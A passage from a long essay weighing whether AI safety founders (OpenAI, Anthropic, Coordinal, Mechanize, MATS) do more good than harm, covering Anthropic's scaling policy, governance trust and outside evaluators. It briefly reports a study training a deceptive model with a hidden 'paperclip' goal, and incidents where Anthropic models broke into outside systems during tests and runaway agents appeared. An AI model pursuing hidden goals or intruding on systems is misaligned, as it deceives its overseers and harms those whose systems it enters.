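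But it may have been an honest mistake, because the founders were also too optimistic about things that mattered less to their self-image. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of the following month. Brockman may also have been exaggerating to keep a donor, because Musk had written that same day that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" and that he might withdraw. Or he may have come to believe the forecast while trying to persuade Musk, as people did in the Munich experiments. The email alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A private estimate from the same week, written only for himself, would have been much more useful, but none of the published journal entries contains one.

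## Anthropic: joining the frontier in order to make it safer

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He and six colleagues then left and founded Anthropic in 2021. They kept the idea that people worried about AI should build it themselves, but gave a broader reason. OpenAI's founders argued mainly that a careful builder should build it first, while Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company can also make its rivals' AI safer, so it could do good even if a rival builds it first.

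### How the company is meant to help

The argument starts with research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to train a deceptive version of its model, Claude. This version would have a harmless public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that the deception might disappear anyway because deceiving people is inefficient. Researchers with only a weak model couldn't be sure that either result would hold for a strong one.

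This is a good reason to have a capable model, but not necessarily the most capable one in the world. The case for competing at the frontier depends more on how Anthropic might influence other companies and governments. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky described three ways:

- Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. One example is its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.
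- It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to behave better to compete for them.
- It can use its access to powerful models to show the world what they can do, and try out policies that governments could later require.

All three work only if someone outside Anthropic acts differently as a result. Its founders can count the safety methods they publish, but to estimate their net impact they need to know which ones rivals adopted only because of Anthropic.

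### From near the frontier to the front

In a 2022 interview, Amodei reportedly said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art but should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations or add to the hype. This comes from a later paraphrase, so his own words may have been more hedged.

In October 2026 Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the reply. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top" and says he has learned repeatedly that it works far better for a company at the frontier. He also says that Anthropic had models of its new Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by waiting. A lead that long goes well beyond staying close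 to the state of the art.

The evidence that a company must be a leader to influence its rivals is mixed. Anthropic's most widely copied idea is probably its 2023 safety policy, and other leading developers soon adopted their own versions. At the time, Anthropic had around 300 employees and was operating "in OpenAI's shadow", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But the company was one of the leaders by 2026, when OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Neither case shows what rivals would have done if Anthropic had been in a different position.

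### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed in advance to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to match each level of danger with a level of protection. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company would pause if the protection wasn't ready. The founders made this decision at the best time, before they had a valuable model waiting for release.

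However, Anthropic could rewrite the policy. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, without having published the full definition of ASL-4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force gave general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs the company had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A document comparing the versions mentioned the change, but the main version history didn't highlight it.

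Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause, citing a "collective action problem". It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also has commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

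The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will try not to lower them merely because it failed to reach them.

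Karnofsky, who argued for the change, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust, since the company abandoned a promise not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

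Both can be right. A clause that allows a company to change its mind means it hasn't lied when it does so. But the clause also made the pledge a much weaker pre-commitment than many people thought, because competition is the kind of pressure that a pledge to pause has to withstand. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals took over, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast.

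### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic's other check on itself is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who elect some of the company's directors. The trustees' share in the company pays them nothing and they can't sell it, so they have no financial reason to favour a risky release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted this because the company's status as a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public.

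Anthropic's general counsel told worried customers in 2023 that a crisis like Altman's dismissal couldn't happen there. One reason is that the trust has no direct power over the chief executive and has to work through the directors it elects.

The trust is supposed to elect a majority of the board, four directors out of seven. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it chooses only three of them freely. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, whom the company can't appoint or remove without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

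Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a model for more tests and the three elected by shareholders want to release it. The seventh director decides, and the trust can't replace her without the committee's agreement. She may well be independent-minded, but she needed the founders' approval to get the job.

The founders could also dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute about safety. The unanimity requirement does protect the trust, though, because any one founder could block its dissolution. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent,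 and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the arrangement a "modest experiment".

Even if the trust's powers were secure, its trustees would need to know when to use them. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and a recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, sees the trust as better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. This is Weiss's worry that outsiders may not recognise a danger insiders have missed.

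Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that agreement between the founders and the trust helped Anthropic delay Mythos. The delay was a significant act of restraint, but it didn't test whether the trust could restrain founders who disagree with it.

### The case that Anthropic does good

Karnofsky argued in 2025 that if Anthropic left the field, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire more of the people who want to work at the frontier. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown on its own, but thinks the loss of careful people inside the industry would outweigh it. In terms of the formula for OpenAI, he thinks *r*, the risk added by extra competition, is small because so many others are already racing.

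The safety benefits, by contrast, could be large. Karnofsky thinks that a company can get most of them while falling only slightly behind its competitors, and that other companies will adopt measures that slow them down so little. This expected influence on other companies is the most distinctive part of the case for Anthropic, because even a perfectly safe company would have little effect on the overall risk if reckless rivals ignored its example.

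Amodei's reply to Calvin gives examples of what Anthropic has done at its own expense:

- It helped pass SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, at a time when regulating AI was unpopular.
- Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their looser rules.
- It offered Mythos only to selected partners at first, so that they could use it to repair their defences before hackers had anything similar.
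- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including through other countries.

Anthropic also resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government designated it a supply-chain risk. All this is hard to explain as advertising. Thezvi, who often criticizes the company, agrees that these decisions hurt it substantially, although he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

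The sacrifices on this list are strong evidence that Amodei isn't merely pretending to care about safety, but they don't show how much good his actions do. They are also much weaker evidence against self-deception, because a self-deceived founder is sincere too and may make real sacrifices for a company that does harm.

### The case that Anthropic does harm

Anthropic's founders were worried about the AI race when they joined it, and the company is now one of the leaders. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company has overtaken OpenAI and plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic include this spending, its in-house chip team, and its heavy investment in using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for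 the industry to slow down.

"Ordinary business" may be the problem. thezvi reads the filing as saying that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company also admits in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

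The second harm is that Anthropic draws talent into frontier AI. It has about 5,300 employees, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says many joined because safety was "the guiding light". Karnofsky himself says some people work on capabilities because they care about safety, and that progress would slow without them. A few of these people might otherwise have joined OpenAI, but others might have gone into safety research or government, or never worked on AI.

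Only a minority of Anthropic's research effort appears to go directly to safety. The company says safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so its share of staff time may be much higher.

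The third harm is that politicians who trust Anthropic may think the industry can look after itself. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Congress would have had less reason to believe the same letter from a careless company. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled both the letter and the bill better. But Anthropic has also warned of the dangers, spending about 80 pages of its draft prospectus on risks that include the possible end of humanity.

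### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides could accept nearly all of these facts and still disagree about the net impact. Suppose Anthropic's methods and influence reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by *s* percentage points, after subtracting any false reassurance. It also brings dangerous AI forward by *m* months, and each lost month of preparation adds *v* points to the risk. Anthropic then does good only if

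s > m × v

The table assumes that a month of preparation is worth 0.1 points. A positive number means that Anthropic lowers the overall risk.

| Months by which it speeds up AI | Its safety work cuts risk by 0.2 points | By 1 point | By 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| 18 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Karnofsky would put Anthropic in the first row, and many critics would put it in the second. Someone who thinks its methods won't work on much more capable systems would also choose the first column.

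When Karnofsky made his argument in July 2025, his interviewer described Anthropic as one of perhaps five leading companies. Anthropic has since moved to the front, so removing it now would probably slow progress more than it would have then, and would relieve more of the pressure on the other companies.

Karnofsky also said that the race is not a coordination problem, because most other players don't want to slow down. Seven months later, Anthropic cited a collective action problem to defend its new policy, which he had advocated. Both positions imply that pausing alone would achieve little. But if rivals never want to slow down, a commitment that depends on their slowing down will never take effect. Such commitments are useful only if some rivals would slow down once they trusted others to do the same.

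In September 2026 the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* OpenAI also held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations. If these rivals are sincere, pressure from Anthropic may have made them go faster than they wanted, which counts against Karnofsky's view. But their response also supports the "race to the top" argument, because Anthropic made a proposal and its competitors endorsed it. The summer's incidents with runaway agents may have done more than Anthropic to prompt that response.

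### Pauses, pacing and evaluators inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. OpenAI reported a pause in some of its training the same month. Anthropic's pause shows that the company will still stop some work when no pledge forces it to. In thezvi's view, Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, so the pause was a harder test than the Mythos delay, which Gadinis notes came when Anthropic felt it was leading. But the pause was short and partial, and it followed embarrassing incidents that gave the company commercial reasons to be careful.

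On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic immediately committed to one part of the proposal, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic regards the rest as useful only if the whole industry takes part.

Anthropic has carried out the first part. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports. It can still ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

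This is a much stronger form of outside review than a report written by the company. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators may not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. But Anthropic itself chose METR. Its own regulatory proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

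METR may also find it harder to stay independent in future. It is funded by donations, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that money goes to AI safety, it could become hard to find an evaluator that has no prospect of receiving any of it.

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Amodei called for a slowdown during those weeks. Anthropic removed many details from the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of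 the speed-up could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

METR's report measured Anthropic's own pace, not how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else. Evaluators inside one company can find out whether its models are dangerous and whether it follows its own rules, but they can't observe what would have happened without the company. They can therefore correct only part of a founder's estimate of her net impact.

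At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would resist business pressure and take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. This sounds stronger than the February policy, but it doesn't specify a test or who decides whether the company has passed it.

The money at stake has grown enormously, with each founder's shares worth more than $20 billion after the listing. A founder with exactly $20 billion who gives away 80% will keep $4 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price costs her $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion. The pledge greatly reduces her selfish reason to avoid a costly pause, but gives her an altruistic reason to avoid it.

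Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it would have to keep paying during a pause. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised more from the listing, so it could afford to stop training for some months. It would still earn money from its existing models.

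### Honest learning or a moved standard

The first sign of self-deception is checking bad news more strictly than good news. Anthropic's letter to Congress fits this pattern because it gave the most comforting explanation of an alarming event, which Anthropic later retracted. Inviting METR to examine its data is evidence against self-deception, because a company that wanted only good news wouldn't have given outsiders so much access.

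The same test applies to critics. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, responding to version 3.0 by saying that he had been right to call the policy empty. He asked people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, not by promises or early signs of hope. That is reasonable for promises, but if he counted early bad signs while ignoring early good ones, he would be making the same mistake. One reader asked where he had made the prediction in advance, which is the right question to ask of both sides.

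A second sign is that beliefs change to suit interests without new evidence. The apparent move from staying near the frontier to leading it suits a company that has become a leader. Amodei says he learned this from experience. He could support the claim by identifying measures that rivals ignored while Anthropic was behind and similar ones that they copied once it was ahead. Another convenient belief appears in the prospectus, where Anthropic tells investors that it has a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Since Anthropic admits in its safety policy that safety work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities, the line in the prospectus is probably salesmanship rather than self-deception.

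The third sign, changing the standard after a bad result, is most relevant to the dropped pledge. Anthropic may have learned that pledging to pause unilaterally was a mistake, or it may have found the pledge inconvenient. Its public explanation would probably be much the same either way, so outsiders need other evidence.

Timing is one kind of evidence. Amodei says the first Mythos-class models existed in February 2026, the month the new policy took effect. Drafts from long before February that already contained the argument about competition would support the view that Anthropic had honestly learned. If the argument appeared only after staff saw that a particular model might not meet the old standard, it would look as if Anthropic had moved the standard. The long delay in releasing Mythos counts somewhat against the suspicion that Anthropic changed the rules to release it quickly.

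It would also help to know what the founders expected in 2023, when they already knew they had competitors. If a memo from that year stated how much competition would make them abandon the pledge, it would show that they had applied a standard they already held. The early warnings in the policy that Karnofsky points to are evidence of this kind, but a general warning that commitments may change would fit almost any later decision. Another test is whether Anthropic ever revises its rules against its own interests, for example by adding a restriction that delays a profitable model.

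The next test may come soon. In version 3.0, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR found that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, and NPR reports that the researchers attribute most of the speed-up to AI tools. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR used different years as its baseline and other causes contributed to the speed-up. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. If Anthropic applies the February definition and shows its calculation, outsiders can check its answer, even if the answer is no. If it changes the definition first and then finds itself below the threshold, the case that it moved the standard will be much stronger.

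## Asking AI safety experts, who disagree

People who have followed Anthropic for years still disagree about whether it does more good than harm, despite its long public record. A founder with a new plan has only the plan, so she will usually ask people who have thought about AI safety for longer than she has. In 2025 the forum LessWrong hosted two long discussions of this kind, one started by a founder seeking advice and the other by a founder giving it.

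### A founder's question

Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta founded Coordinal Research to automate AI safety research. Its funding pitch described a system that would take a research plan, look up the background, write the software, evaluate the experiments and produce a report, for roughly $100 a project. AI developers were already automating capabilities research, and the founders wanted safety research to keep up.

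A system that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research too. Coordinal promised to keep the system private, let only vetted alignment researchers use it, and publish only its output. This would stop other companies from using the system directly. But the output would include benchmarks and code that anyone could use, and a convincing demonstration would show other companies that the idea works.

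In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Thibodeau wrote that he had spent three years undecided about founding a company and got "constant whiplash" from the advice. People gave him opposite verdicts on the same startup, and sometimes one person reversed their verdict a month later. He could stay safe by not starting a company, start one that made money without working on the important problems, or trust his intuition and build something controversial.

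The table lists the criticisms he had heard, and one from the replies, alongside more favourable views. The favourable view of automated research is Coordinal's own, and the others come from people who replied to him.

| Kind of company | Unfavourable view | More favourable view |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Does the developers' homework and makes them look safer | Net positive |
| Protection against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model break its rules) | Somebody will solve this anyway, and it isn't the core problem | Two existing companies are doing great work |
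| Automated safety research | Really capabilities research | Stops safety research from falling behind |
| Frontier developer that invests heavily in safety | Net negative | Debatable |

When two advisers disagree, each may know something the other doesn't. An adviser who reverses her own verdict within a month is more worrying, because she may be close to guessing. Thibodeau doesn't say who these advisers were, or whether he changed his plan between the two conversations. He could have tested whether an adviser's verdict would change even if the plan didn't by giving her the same written description twice, some weeks apart.

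### Mechanize and Epoch

Thibodeau asked his question because of a dispute about another startup. In April 2025 three people left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to found Mechanize. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) said they would build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. They estimated that the world's workers earn around $60 trillion a year and hoped to automate all of this work "as soon as possible". The plan drew enough ridicule that Fortune covered the reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025).

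People worried about AI risk complained that some of Epoch's funding had come from donors who wanted to make AI safer, while its former staff were now trying to speed AI up. Epoch's defenders replied that it had set out to understand AI and had never promised to slow it down.

Mechanize isn't a clear case of self-deception. Its founders think rapid automation will make people much richer, and they say so, rather than claiming to make AI safer while doing the reverse. All three founders now have a financial reason to keep believing that automation is good, but Barnett had publicly disputed the usual arguments about AI risk before he had a company to defend, so the company can't explain those opinions.

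Some of the disagreement was about values. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch and stayed there, told critics that he also wanted faster development, partly so that his family could benefit sooner. He said he wouldn't wait a hundred years to cut the risk that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, although he didn't think anyone faced that choice. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people alive today would probably accept the delay, even if she agreed with all of Sevilla's forecasts. A founder who hears opposite verdicts from two advisers should find out whether they disagree about forecasts or values.

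### What the replies disagreed about

The top reply to Thibodeau came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thinks almost all startups are good for the world, including those that generate art and music with AI. The harmful ones are a small group that try to build very powerful AI or use AI to speed up AI research. But he thinks people from the AI safety community end up in this group surprisingly often, because they take these technologies more seriously than other entrepreneurs do. That gives them a commercial advantage there, which draws in those who want to make money.

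Habryka later explained that he had been thinking of companies in general, and that asking which ones would do a lot for safety was "a very different question". A company can have a positive net impact just by selling something useful and harming nobody, so he and Thibodeau could easily have judged a startup differently without disagreeing about any fact.

Another commenter rejected Thibodeau's suggestion that safety-minded people give up on startups too easily. The commenter wrote that many such people had started companies and that, as far as the commenter could tell, "every single one of those companies has been net negative". The commenter later called this too general and limited it to generalist frontier companies, which build the most capable all-purpose models. They thought companies with narrower products and almost no chance of accelerating AGI were probably net positive.

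The original claim counts every company like the founder's testing company as harmful, but the corrected claim doesn't apply to hers. If she read only the first comment, she might give up a good plan. In the same thread, the commenter was also confident that the median idea someone thinks is net positive is actually net negative, and it isn't clear whether they still thought so after the correction. This matters because the value of a typical idea is the prior in the earlier calculation of the optimizer's curse. Lowering it from +0.5 to −0.5 raised the chance that the founder's own idea was harmful from 13% to 41%.

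One reply proposed removing the temptation to pursue growth above all else by selling somebody the right to buy the startup for a billion dollars. Its founders would then gain nothing from making it worth more. Somebody objected that OpenAI had tried this with its profit cap. The proposer answered that OpenAI had done the opposite, because the cap gave the company a reason to pursue strategies that would return far more than the limit if they worked. However, the buyer would profit from any value above a billion dollars and could take over the company at that point, so the plan would give control of a powerful AI company to the person with the most to gain from expanding it.

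### How Kidd and Habryka judge MATS

Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* calls it the world's largest talent pipeline for AI safety research. In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should give founders more status, and acknowledged his own interest as a founder. Habryka, whose doubts about new safety organisations came up earlier, also runs an organisation in the field. He had published essays that same week on how people game selection processes.

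Habryka and Kidd began with different examples. When Habryka thinks of AI safety founders, he thinks of the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by Mechanize. Kidd named 16 organisations as his central examples of success, including Apollo Research, METR and MATS itself. Each list is a reference class, a set of past projects used to make a first estimate of how a new one will turn out. Neither is a fair sample, because Habryka's consists mostly of organisations that became very large and Kidd chose ones that he thinks went well. A founder would get a better estimate from a list of everyone who started a safety organisation in a given year, including those she has never heard of.

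They also disagreed about whether MATS was getting better at choosing people. Kidd said it was, and gave these figures:

- MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.
- It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026.
- Mentors' ratings of participants, their scores on a coding test and the jobs they went on to had all improved steadily.

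Habryka thought that participants had been getting worse for several cohorts, because MATS wasn't measuring whether they understood the problem. He claimed that at the end of the programme, half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. Falling acceptance rates didn't impress Habryka, because he worried that a popular programme attracts people who have learned how to look like good candidates.

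Habryka took the mentors' ratings more seriously, but suspected that MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted programming and machine-learning skills. For example, if mentors who care about strategy give participants 6 out of 10 on average and mentors who care about technical skill give them 8, increasing the share of technical mentors from 30% to 70% raises the average rating from 6.6 to 7.4, even though no mentor thinks participants have improved. Habryka asked whether Kidd had the ratings broken down by mentor, which would reveal this. Kidd didn't give a breakdown, but agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about technical research. He considered this a strength, and said researchers can learn strategy on the job.

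Someone who had attended both the fourth and the eighth MATS programmes thought quality had perhaps fallen slightly, although the earlier group also had more very weak members. A few people in the later group seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. The same person suggested asking applicants some basic questions about alignment, without internet access. Giving participants the same test as they leave would show whether half of them really can't explain the risk, but not how much this matters for someone who will spend her career running experiments.

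Votes on the forum were a poor guide to who was right. One critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on real problems with mentors who worked on easy, useless ones. Five hours later he added a note that his comment had received too many votes because it was "political and aggressive". He also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered.

Habryka offered Kidd a five-year bet, with a panel as judge. The bet seems to have been about a group of young organisations Kidd had praised, not about MATS. Kidd had named seven, including Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Nothing in the thread shows that Kidd accepted.

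Suppose Kidd expected each of the seven to have an 80% chance of turning out well, and Habryka put it at 40%. The panel would be about 3.6 times as likely to approve of exactly five if Kidd's estimate were right than if Habryka's were. After that result, an observer who started out undecided should be 78% confident that Kidd had judged these organisations better. The panel would still have to guess what would have happened without the organisations. But both men would have recorded their predictions before anyone knew the results, which advisers in this field rarely do.

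### Paradoxical impact

Adam Scholl replied to Kidd with a story about his own recruiting. Between 2018 and 2020 he helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit staff at workshops for computer scientists. His most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and decided by the end to work on it. A few months later this person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing that when Scholl replied.

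Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", after medicines that act on the right part of the body but have the opposite of the intended effect. He still thinks the workshops probably did more good than harm, and the recruit might have gone to OpenAI without him. He warns about any plan that works by changing what other people do. A recruiter spends a few hours with someone who may then work for decades, so the recruiter has a large effect but very little idea of what it will be. The people easiest to persuade may also be the most confused about what would help.

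Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies, by his own estimate. About 80% work on AI safety, including the 22% of all alumni who do so at for-profit companies. Suppose each safety researcher in a group of 100 alumni counts as +1. If safety work is as useful inside companies as elsewhere, the total is +80, and the two people in capabilities would each have to do 40 times as much harm as a typical safety researcher does good to cancel it. If the 22 at for-profit companies instead count as −1 each, the total is +36, and the two would each have to do 18 times as much harm. Either number is high for an ordinary engineer, but quite possible for someone who makes an important discovery.

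The 2% also depends on when somebody counts. If Scholl had surveyed his workshop participants on the last day, he would have counted his recruit as a success. Kidd pointed out that the safety community thought much better of OpenAI in those days and may come to disapprove of some companies that MATS alumni are joining now. If it does, the figure could get worse even if nobody changes jobs.

### The unilateralist's curse

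Another commenter told Kidd that safety founders should be risk-averse, and mentioned the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a venture would have a net impact of −1, and any of ten people could start it. Each estimates its impact honestly, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. A person will think the venture good if their error is greater than +1, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. Each person therefore has a 69% chance of rejecting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.6915¹⁰, or 2.5%, so there is a 97.5% chance that at least one of them thinks it should go ahead.

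With three people the chance would be 67%, and with five, 84%. Kidd is less worried because he thinks few safety startups could do serious harm, given how hard the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. If he is right, the curse still produces ventures that shouldn't exist, but they mostly waste effort.

Consulting the others helps a great deal. If all ten acted on the average of their estimates, the error in that average would have a standard deviation of 0.63, and they would wrongly approve the venture about 6% of the time.

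Letting any one expert veto the plan would be a mistake, though. If the venture were really worth +1, each person would have a 31% chance of thinking it harmful, and the chance of at least one objection would be 97.5%. Thibodeau had heard an objection to every kind of company he listed, which is what he should expect even if all of them were good ideas.

A founder can also create the curse herself by asking advisers one at a time until somebody approves. If the plan is really worth −1, she will need 3.2 conversations on average to find a supporter. She may then sincerely tell donors that she consulted experts, having forgotten the earlier advisers or decided that they didn't understand her.

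### How far advice should move a founder

To decide how much weight to give her advisers, a founder can also use the formula that Smith and Winkler proposed for shrinking an optimistic estimate. In the table, a typical venture is worth 0, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and her advisers put her plan at +2 on average.

| Whom she asks | Standard deviation of the error in their average | Weight on their verdict | Corrected estimate |
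|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 2 | 0.20 | +0.4 |
| Ten advisers who err independently | 0.63 | 0.71 | +1.4 |
| Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.31 | +0.6 |

A founder learns only a little more from ten like-minded advisers than from one, and AI safety experts have reasons to be like-minded. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that non-profits in the field learn what counts as good work from funders, AI developers and whatever has prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter thought these influences overlap, because the largest funder has a similar worldview to Anthropic's. Kidd tries to counter this by putting people with divergent views on the committee that selects MATS mentors, but he admits that choosing the committee also introduces some bias.

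It is hard to consult a balanced group of experts, even for someone with no company to promote. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was meant to record what experts in the field believed, but everyone interviewed already took the idea of existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody from the institute was available to answer. A founder who asks her friends, her investors and the people who reply to her emails will probably consult a narrower group.

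The table also assumes that an adviser's error has a standard deviation of 2, which is a guess. Researchers have checked invention reviewers' ratings against how the inventions turned out, but neither of these discussions produced a similar check for AI safety advisers. If the true standard deviation were 4, a single adviser's +2 would be worth only about +0.1. A founder can't tell from an adviser's seniority or confidence which figure is closer.

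A founder can still learn from advisers who give her something to check. One person who replied to Thibodeau gave no verdict on Coordinal but asked how any AI safety startup becomes a business: who the customer is and why they would buy. The same person added that the big AI companies had better tools and more money than any newcomer. A founder can investigate all of this within weeks by talking to possible customers and looking at what AI developers are about to release.

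Those turned out to be the questions that mattered for Coordinal. The founders hadn't settled whether it should be a charity or a company when Mehta, tired of the uncertainty, set up a company in a day. He then told donors that their gifts, about $125,000 in total, had become an investment, and that rules to protect the mission would follow over the coming months. Thibodeau left that October. Mehta wound the company down in spring 2026, after a grant-maker turned down his request for $1 million.

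By then AI developers had built much of what he was working on into their own products. He concluded that they build most tools of this kind anyway, and faster than a small outside organisation can. If so, Coordinal would have done little of either the harm feared by people who warned him that automated research was really capabilities research or the good its supporters hoped for.

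## Inventors whom outside reviewers told to stop

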